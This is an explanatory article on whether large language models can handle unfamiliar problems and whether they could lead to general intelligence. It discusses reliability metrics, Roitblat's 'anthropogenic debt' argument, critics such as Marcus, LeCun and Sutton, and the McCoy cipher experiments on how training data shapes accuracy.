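# Large language models as a route to general intelligence: how reliable they are on unfamiliar problems

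## Language models, familiar problems and unfamiliar ones

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, write programs and handle customer requests. In each case, software turns the problem into text, and the model continues that text.

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Some hold that a language model is reliable only on problems similar to those in its training data. On that view, language models cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can handle the whole range of problems people handle. Others hold that training on enough varied text and tasks produces methods that also work on new kinds of problem. Much of the disagreement depends on what "unfamiliar", "reliable" and "general" mean.

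### How a model is made

The unit of text that a model reads and writes is the token, roughly a short word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a huge collection of text and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program scores these predictions with a quantity known as the loss:

loss = average over all positions of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

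Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the loss. The formula does not measure truth or problem-solving, but a low loss on a page of worked algebra requires good predictions of the next line, so pretraining also produces some skill at algebra.

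Few developers publish their full training process. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in order. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage of 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and a third, of 50 or 100 billion, on long documents. The institute then fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied reinforcement learning. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, the first three stages took about 47 days and everything after them about nine.

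In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and a checker scores its attempts. The checker may be a stored answer, a suite of software tests or a proof checker. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that Olmo 3 consumed, describes how a generator runs the model to produce attempts and a trainer then updates the parameters to make better-scoring attempts more probable. Olmo 3's developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because those provided too little information for updating the parameters.

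Many current models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain allows more steps, and later steps can use the partial results already written. The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, which is one reason two attempts at the same problem can differ.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes it as a combination of a model, tools and a harness, the software that runs the two together. The model writes a request, for example to run a program, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A test score therefore measures the whole combination, not only the model. On 284 software tasks from *SWE Atlas*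 (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.5% of the time in OpenAI's own harness and 38.0% in a minimal one, a difference only a little larger than the margin of error.

### Four ways for a problem to be new

A problem is in distribution for a model if it comes from the same range of problems as the training data, and out of distribution if it does not. The terms come from statistics, where the range is often easy to describe, such as photographs of cats and dogs. The range is much harder to describe for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, counts the goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as part of the distribution. A familiar task can become unfamiliar when someone changes the tool the model uses to perform it.

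Problems can be new in different ways, and the mildest is new wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" but wants the same thing. Rewording should not affect performance, but when they gave agents five paraphrases of each task, some models were much more sensitive to the change than others.

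A problem can also require a new combination of known steps. In *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a model separately on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of a polynomial. They then test it on a problem that requires both skills, finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factoring gives (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

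A problem can also be unfamiliar because it requires more steps of the same method than the training problems did. In *OMEGA*, a model trains on counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and is then tested on a dodecagon. *OMEGA* gives each problem template a number for complexity and takes training problems from below a threshold and test problems from above it, so "out of distribution" has an exact meaning within the experiment.

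The last kind of problem involves new rules or concepts. A programming language would be new in this way to a reader who had never heard of computers, and so would a game whose rules the player must discover by playing, as in the ARC-AGI-3 test. In a weaker form, the rules stay the same but the practised method no longer helps. *OMEGA* trains models to count five-letter words from a small stock of letters by going through cases. It then tests them on counting words of length n when the stock holds n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through cases is impractical for general n, but there are 3ⁿ possible strings and the stock rules out only the three that repeat one letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

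These kinds match only loosely the scale that the AI researcher Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His local generalization covers new examples of a known task, broad generalization covers a whole field of related tasks, as in making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. He also distinguishes problems that are new to the system from those that are new to its developer too. If the developer foresaw a problem and prepared for it, success shows less about the system.

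### What is familiar to a model

Judging how familiar a problem is to a model requires knowing what the model trained on, and for most models nobody outside the laboratory knows this. Ettinger and colleagues point out that even the leading open work on reinforcement learning starts from models whose parameters are public but whose pretraining data are not. Laboratories also train models on tasks they write or generate themselves. Publishing all this data would not solve the problem, because a search for exact wording misses the same puzzle in another language or with different numbers, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two problems are.

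A model's reasoning sometimes contains traces of its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that it gave Google's Gemini 3 puzzles as grids of whole numbers, without naming the puzzles or mentioning colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code those puzzles use. This is good evidence that such puzzles were well represented in training, but it does not show how many there were or whether the model needed them to find the answer.

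Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures of how familiar a problem is to a model. When a model's training data is open, they can count how often the problem or its parts occur in it. For closed models, they have to extrapolate. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take images as well as text, measured how much the training data of open models overlapped with its unusual images. It estimated with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5% for at least nine in ten open models, and based its argument about closed models on that estimate. The inference is reasonable but far from certain, because closed laboratories may have data that open ones lack.

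A problem's publication date is another proxy for its unfamiliarity to a model. A problem published after the model's training cutoff cannot appear word for word in the training data, though a nearly identical older problem may. Newly written tasks work on a similar principle. Raghavendra and colleagues had software engineers write new tasks, then compared the models' solutions with the reference solutions for signs of memorization. However, the tasks concerned public code, which the models may have seen in training.

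Training a model from scratch on chosen text gives the cleanest control over what is unfamiliar to it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that it is difficult to say what is truly out of distribution for a model with massive pretraining, and instead uses a small model trained only on simple stories free of spelling mistakes. Typos can then be added to any share of the words, and the input is known to be new to the model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They showed models of this type a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing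 a plus to a minus.

Even here the control was imperfect. The talkie model could name the American president of 1936 because the filter had missed some later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a systematic check for such leaks. The check uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leaked text. These models are also small compared with commercial ones, so a failure may come from their size rather than the unfamiliarity of the task.

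### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

Whether a model can ever solve a problem is a question of capability. Whether it solves the problem every time is a question of reliability. Milletarì and Kundu give the standard measures. For one problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is p;
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
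- all-k success, the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds, is pᵏ.

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the two quantities move apart quickly.

| Attempts (k) | At least one correct (pass@k) | All correct (all-k success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 10.7% |

Which column matters depends on how the model is used. *τ-bench* (2024), a test built on simulated customer service, introduced all-k success for work that demands consistency, and contrasted such work with programming, where unit tests can pick out the one good attempt among many. Without a checker, a high pass@k is of little practical use. It can also overstate a model's ability, since random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@10 of 94%.

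The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p is the success rate on a single problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that attempts are often not independent, in which case all-k success differs from pᵏ. Milletarì and Kundu warn against using an average over many problems as p. Suppose a model always solves 80% of the problems on a test and never solves the rest. Its average score is 80%, and its all-k success and pass@k are also 80% for every k.

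Real results lie between these extremes. GPT-5.4 averaged 43.5% on *SWE Atlas* and solved 29.2% of the tasks on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it and the attempts had been independent, it would have solved only about 8% all three times. Much of its success therefore came from tasks it solved repeatedly, although its score was still a third lower when all three attempts had to succeed. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. It never solved any of the 18 tasks in another group. It appears to lack a capability those tasks require, but three attempts per task are few. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail all three attempts 86% of the time.

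Models can become more accurate without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two tests. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period. Their reliability score combined repeatability, tolerance of changed conditions and the match between stated confidence and results. It rose moderately on a cleaned-up version of *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. They turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, so some of the variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. They used only one harness per test, and another might have given steadier results.

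### Two accounts of why models succeed

According to the coverage account, a model succeeds only where its training data contained closely similar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation defends a version of this account. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field if pretraining covered the field well and answers can be checked exactly. It adds that these models still depend on training on particular tasks, though they now learn chains of reasoning as well as answers. Roitblat, a critic of current AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) from the premise that language models treat every problem as one of learning language patterns.

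According to the general-method account, training gives a model methods that carry over to new kinds of problem. One argument for it is that models have limited space. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 170 tokens per parameter, so it cannot have stored its training text in full, and a procedure for addition takes less space than a list of sums. The reply is that thousands of narrow shortcuts would save space too. Individual successes seldom show which account is right. Levine and colleagues think the talkie model's decoder suggests some grasp of inverse operations, but the prompt contained the encoder, and the solution differed from it by one character.

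The two accounts lead to different, measurable predictions about accuracy on problems that are equally difficult but differ in how closely the training data resemble them. Difficulty could be judged, for instance, by the number of steps in the shortest solution. If the coverage account is right, accuracy should fall steeply as the resemblance weakens, and the model should fail even easy problems when the data contained nothing similar. If the general-method account is right, accuracy should depend on difficulty, so it should stay roughly level across these problems.

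This test is fair only if the experimenter fixes the measure of resemblance beforehand. Otherwise, supporters of the coverage account can explain any success by supposing there is a similar problem that nobody has found yet. Supporters of the general-method account can likewise blame every failure on unreliability. Repeated attempts make that explanation harder to defend, because a model whose method works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

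### What counts as general intelligence

The implications of either account for AGI depend on how AGI is defined. The oldest definition still in use is based on the range of problems a system can handle. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Two decades later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon described "general intelligent action" as having the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation the system's behaviour suits its ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

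Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills at tasks it was not prepared for. He objects to measuring it by performance. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, which shows an ability to learn, but a chess program may have only the skill its programmers gave it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

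*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that each definition has a weakness. Definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them. When testers apply Chollet's definition through one class of abstract puzzle, it can become so narrow that it measures only aptitude for those puzzles. The choice of definition also changes what the coverage account would rule out. A model that depended entirely on coverage could in principle meet the definition by range if its developers supplied examples of every kind of problem that people solve, but it could not meet Chollet's, which counts the need for all those examples against it.

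## The argument that one method cannot solve every kind of problem

The coverage account describes where language models succeed. Roitblat gives a reason to expect this pattern, based on how people build the models rather than on test scores. He concludes that current and foreseeable models cannot reach general intelligence, by which he, like Simon, means handling the full range of problems people handle.

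### How the argument runs

Roitblat notes that people turn every problem into text for the model. In his view, the model then always responds the same way, by paraphrasing its training text, so it can solve a problem only if that text contains a suitable pattern.

Roitblat next asks who does the work, and borrows a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2012:

learning = representation + evaluation + optimization

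The plus signs only list the components. Representation is the form in which the machine receives a problem and can express a solution, such as tokens and layers of a network. Evaluation is the score that separates better solutions from worse ones, such as the loss. Optimization is the search for parameters that improve the score. Roitblat argues that people supply the representation and the evaluation and choose the optimization procedure. He lists 17 human contributions, from the training data to the prompt, and one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters during training by a procedure called gradient descent.

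Roitblat calls the human share of the work "anthropogenic debt", because a generally intelligent machine would have to take it over. In chess, one of his examples, programs could play well only after someone, perhaps Adriaan de Groot or Claude Shannon in the 1940s or 1950s, had represented the game as a branching tree of moves and replies. Another example is Mikhail Bongard's puzzles, in which the solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and has to name the feature. In 2018 the programmer Sergii Kharagorgiev trained a network on a million images built from 24 kinds of shape, and changed the task to choosing which of two drawings belonged with a group. The network did fairly well on this easier task. Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev, who had turned an open question into a multiple-choice one.

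### Well-structured, ill-structured and insight problems

Roitblat takes the idea of a well-structured problem from a 1973 paper by Simon. Such a problem has a starting state, a goal, a set of allowed moves between states and a definite test for a solution. Chess fits this description, and so does training a network, where each state is a setting of the parameters and each move is a small adjustment to them.

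An ill-structured problem lacks some of these parts. Someone who wants to protect Venice from the sea could raise the city, build barriers at the entrance to the lagoon or try to reduce carbon emissions. Each choice defines a different problem, and years later people may still disagree about whether it worked. Roitblat observes that people usually simplify such problems into well-structured ones before applying AI, and that a solution to the simplified problem may not solve the original.

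Insight problems are difficult for another reason. The solver cannot tell whether a step brings the answer closer, and makes no real progress until they find a new way of looking at the problem. Roitblat quotes a 1990 comparison by Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone who has lost a diamond in a huge dark room can either grope along the floor or look for the light switch.

His main example is the mutilated checkerboard. A full board has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each covers two neighbouring squares. Removing two opposite corners, which always have the same colour (here red), leaves 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover them.

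A search program would place dominoes one at a time and back up whenever it got stuck. Even the full board has more than 12 million complete coverings, so nobody would attempt this by hand, but a computer could try every possibility and prove that no covering exists. The proof would apply only to that board, and the program would have to start again for a ten-by-ten board.

The colouring argument is much shorter. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one red. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, but the board has 32 black and 30 red, so no covering exists. The argument also works for larger boards with an even number n of squares on each side, because removing two opposite corners leaves n²/2 squares of one colour and n²/2 − 2 of the other.

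Roitblat somewhat overstates the power of this insight when he writes that it would show immediately whether a larger board could be covered. A board with unequal numbers of the two colours cannot be covered, but a board with equal numbers may be impossible to cover too. For example, if both neighbours of a red corner and two red squares elsewhere are removed from a full board, thirty squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the corner.

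There is also an algorithm that settles every such board. It treats each square as a point, links neighbouring squares, and uses a standard matching algorithm to check whether all the points can be paired along the links. The number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the board. A puzzle that demands insight from a person can therefore be routine for an algorithm once somebody has recast it as a matching problem. Roitblat could reply that the recasting was the hard part. He accepts that models can report insights that people have published, but denies that they could solve an insight problem with no known answer. He also denies that they could change from groping to looking for the switch unless a designer had built in both methods.

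### Which premises are empirical

Roitblat's argument mixes descriptions of engineering, a definition and claims that experiments could refute.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People turn every problem into text to be continued | Description | True of a text-only model; an agent also has tools |
| People supply the representation, data, goal and evaluation | Empirical | How much of this work models can take over |
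| The machine only adjusts parameters | Description | True of training, but leaves out what a trained model does |
| A model succeeds only where its training text holds a suitable pattern | Empirical | Accuracy as resemblance to the training data weakens |
| Current methods cannot solve insight problems that have no known answer | Empirical | Success on problems that need a new representation |
| General intelligence must cover every kind of problem | Definition | The purpose of the definition |

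The descriptions are mostly accurate, but they would support the conclusion only if a system trained on a single objective learned only one way to solve problems, or if the people who designed the learner thereby fixed what it could learn.

### One training objective and many possible methods

Writing every problem as text does not by itself restrict how a system solves it. An ordinary computer turns every problem into strings of ones and zeros, yet it uses different methods for chess and payroll. But programmers write those methods, whereas a language model has to acquire its methods in training.

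Parameter adjustment does not restrict the method either, because it happens during training. When a trained model answers a question, its parameters normally stay fixed and the network runs the computation they define. Gradient descent finds the solver in small steps, but this does not show that the solver must also work in small steps.

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that a sufficiently powerful network trained to predict varied text learns something of the world that produced the text. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting which words occur together, but predicting varied text well takes much more. They paraphrase a social media post as saying that a model predicts the next token by doing "whatever it takes". The training objective does permit any method that predicts well, but it does not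 guarantee that training will find a general one when a set of shortcuts would lower the loss almost as much.

Roitblat answers that a correct result never shows which method produced it. This is a fair objection to many claims about reasoning in models, but it applies equally to his own claim that models paraphrase.

Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* discusses a 2025 study in which Apple researchers gave models the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short recursive rule solves it for any number of discs: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the rest on top. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255. Anthropic's Claude scored less than 80% with seven discs and almost never succeeded with eight,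 and supplying the rule did not help.

A constant error rate cannot explain such a sharp drop. A model that was equally likely to make an error on every move and completed 127 moves 80% of the time would still complete 255 moves about 64% of the time. The study is good evidence that those models did not reliably carry out the general method, even when they were given it. It is weaker evidence about language models in general. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, and two readers commented below his article that other chatbots had solved eight and nine, though a single success does not establish reliability.

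### Whether human design limits what a system learns

Evolution is a counterexample to the idea that one criterion produces one method. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and it produced brains that can prove theorems. This shows that a simple criterion can lead to general abilities, but not that predicting text is a rich enough criterion. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from biology. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet it can move and handle objects in unfamiliar situations. He infers that animal brains are built from the start to model the physical world, whereas a language model begins with only a mechanism for learning patterns.

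The comparison with schooling is more damaging to the idea of anthropogenic debt. A pupil receives notation, a syllabus, exercises and marks, the same ingredients that Roitblat counts as human contributions to a model. Lupyan et al. point out that few people could invent number words, and that adults who lack them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers. By Roitblat's standard, nearly everyone has a large anthropogenic debt. He could answer that humanity as a whole made these tools without a teacher, and that a pupil may one day add to them. That answer is reasonable, but his objection would then be that models cannot create new representations, rather than that they received help, and that claim has to be tested by experiment.

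Systems can go beyond what their designers knew. People gave Google DeepMind's AlphaZero the rules of Go, a way to encode the board and the goal of winning. It then played against itself and found moves that no person had seen. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) reports that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, uses this example to show what real discovery looks like. But Go is well-structured, so we can learn little from AlphaZero about problems whose goal is unclear.

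It can also be hard to tell how much of a result comes from people and how much from the model. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues compared a language model working alone with two groups of doctors, one of which could consult the model. Lupyan et al. cite the study as a case of apparently superhuman diagnosis. Roitblat replies that the researchers had spent a long time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes, and he credits the difference in results to the prompt writers. This is a real flaw in the comparison, but the refined prompt contained no worked examples, so the medical skill must have come largely from the trained model.

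*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified a proof by Claude and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. If so, the proof refutes the idea that a model can contribute only to problems people have already solved. Alpöge guided the work for months, however, so it is unclear how much of the reframing was his.

### Critics who want another mechanism

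The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. He wants hybrid systems that use a neural network to recognize patterns and symbolic software, which follows explicit rules, to plan. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 experiment at Tufts University that used a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural system 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. A symbolic planner needs explicit states and moves, so the result concerns well-structured problems.

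Marcus's emphasis has shifted during 2026. In February, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on known tasks show better statistical approximation and do not amount to general intelligence. After OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the unreleased system might be a real step toward AGI or might have no generality at all, and that the company had disclosed too little to tell. He takes a similar view of the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). The proof depended on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and business and biology have nothing comparable.

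Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) also reports Marcus's claim that the laboratories have quietly adopted his approach, surrounding their models with conventional code since late 2023 while telling the public that they simply make the models larger. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming agent, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around the basic loop of requests and results. This supports Marcus on one point, that the most capable products are not bare language models. But the infrastructure mainly manages permissions, tools and memory, while the knowledge of the subject comes from the model. The Tufts planner had a much larger role because it worked out the moves itself.

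Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects language models as the foundation for general intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at the RAISE conference in July he called them a dead end and explained why he had left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI. A world model represents an environment and predicts how it will change. In Paris in September, he repeated that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns an internal representation of its surroundings and makes predictions about that representation instead of predicting the next word.

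The Riemann proof did not change LeCun's mind. When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes readers who objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. LeCun's examples are a serious objection to claims of complete generality and human-like efficiency, but they are weaker evidence on whether a language model can solve a new kind of problem that someone can put in writing.

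Richard Sutton objects that language models imitate people, learn from a fixed collection of data and stop learning once in use. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company, and founded Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the lab's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, recorded after the founding, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

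Tenenbaum, who studies computational models of the mind at MIT, would still use language models, but for a narrower task. He describes work by Lio Wong and colleagues in which a language model translates a sentence into a probabilistic program, code that sets out possible states of the world and how likely each one is. A separate procedure then updates those probabilities based on what the system has observed or been told. He thinks this design could be more robust than scaling, though he calls scaling a bet worth pursuing for anyone with a trillion dollars. As evidence that something is missing, he notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score in December 2025 on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest, but scored under 75% on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders.

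The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposes a still smaller change in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026). He would label the training text with the relations it describes, such as who insulted whom, and then train a model in much the usual way. The model could then learn rules and combine them with a known margin of error. For instance, if two rules are each right 90% of the time, both are right at least 80% of the time, because their errors together affect at most 20% of cases. In his account, being educable requires not only generalizing from large amounts of data but also learning from a single instruction and chaining together what one has learned.

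These critics agree that predicting text is not enough, but they disagree about anthropogenic debt, Roitblat's term for a system's dependence on human contributions. Marcus, Tenenbaum and Valiant want people to build in more structure, which would increase this debt. Sutton wants a learner that depends less on human knowledge. But his agents would still need a goal, and Roitblat objects to defining intelligence as the maximization of some quantity because somebody has to choose the quantity.

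### Defenders of language training and scaling

Leaders of the large laboratories are more optimistic. Infobae reports that in February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restated his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. The success of harnesses makes it harder to attribute what the products can do to scale alone, but it does not refute the hypothesis, since a harness may get more out of a model without being the source of its abilities.

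OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and expected it within a couple of years. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he describes AGI as still "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. That is a narrower range of tasks than Simon's and leaves out most of LeCun's examples.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further after the Riemann proof. He argued that AI now exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, and that models had not been held back elsewhere by a lack of "raw intelligence". In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he allows that other fields also required domain-specific knowledge, context and know-how. This brings him closer to the critics than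 his conclusion suggests, because if models need new preparation for each field, the coverage account predicts much the same thing. Wang, Brockman and Amodei have a commercial interest in the answer, and so do LeCun and Sutton, whose companies are building the alternatives.

Lupyan et al. make the more modest argument that language is unusually good training material because earlier generations have already packed useful abstractions into it. They do not predict when AGI will arrive. Part of their evidence is that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe, and that adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some reasoning tasks that involve no words. Tenenbaum draws on brain studies in which language and other kinds of thinking use separate systems, and concludes that a language model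 captures only the language part. Lupyan et al. reply that a skill can depend on language for its development even if it later runs in a different part of the brain.

Lupyan et al. also describe a direct test of their view. Researchers would train some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then compare them on wordless versions of the same tasks. Lupyan et al. expect the networks without language to manage the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, but to struggle with analogies, understanding other people's beliefs and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

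## How accuracy depends on what the training data covered

Researchers have already run narrower experiments than the one Lupyan et al. propose, varying how common a task or piece of text is in the training data and measuring the effect on accuracy. Several show the steep fall in accuracy that the coverage account predicts, but the cause of the fall is harder to establish.

### Why likely text is easier for a text predictor

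A model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derive this prediction from Bayes' rule. For an input x and a possible answer y, the rule gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

P(y), the prior, is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, ignoring the input. P(x | y) measures how well the input fits that answer. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

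The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Only one message fits each coded text, so P(x | y) should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a model estimates P(x | y) as 0.9 for the correct message and 0.01 for a wrong one, but the wrong message is 1,000 times more likely as English. Multiplying each estimate by the prior gives a ratio of 0.9 to 10, so the wrong message scores about 11 times higher. If both messages were equally likely as English, the correct one would score 90 times higher.

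McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as though it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so. GPT-4's errors often fit this description. For example, when given a coded version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

They also predict that rare tasks will be harder than common ones of equal complexity, because the model has seen fewer examples of them. Unlikely inputs should also be harder, but the effect should be weaker because it arises only when the model needs experience with that particular input.

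### The cipher experiment

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 simple tasks. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They made the least likely set by shuffling all but the first and last words of the second set's sentences, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

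GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. As predicted, unlikely inputs had a smaller effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. A later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same kinds of effect.

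GPT-4 could hardly have memorized the shuffled sentences, so to get 13% of them right it must have had some procedure for turning coded letters back into plain ones. If errors in a nine-word sentence are independent and every word has to be right, 13% corresponds to about 80% accuracy per word, and 51% to about 93%. A moderate difference in accuracy on single words can therefore produce a large difference on whole sentences. A person decoding by hand would also use the sense of the sentence to correct occasional slips, which is impossible after shuffling. The result is consistent with a general but error-prone procedure, helped by knowledge of what people usually write.

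Comparing common and rare tasks supports the coverage account better. People on internet forums hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and this shift is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. Both models did much better with 13. GPT-4 also correctly applied the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, to the number 328. When the formula was (7/5)x + 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The cipher comparison is not perfectly fair, though, because moving 13 places forward in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as moving 13 places back, so a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer.

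McCoy and colleagues claim that unlikely cases are harder for language models, not that models cannot solve them. Most of their tests used simple prompts that did not ask for a chain of thought.

### Later versions of the experiment

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to write a chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

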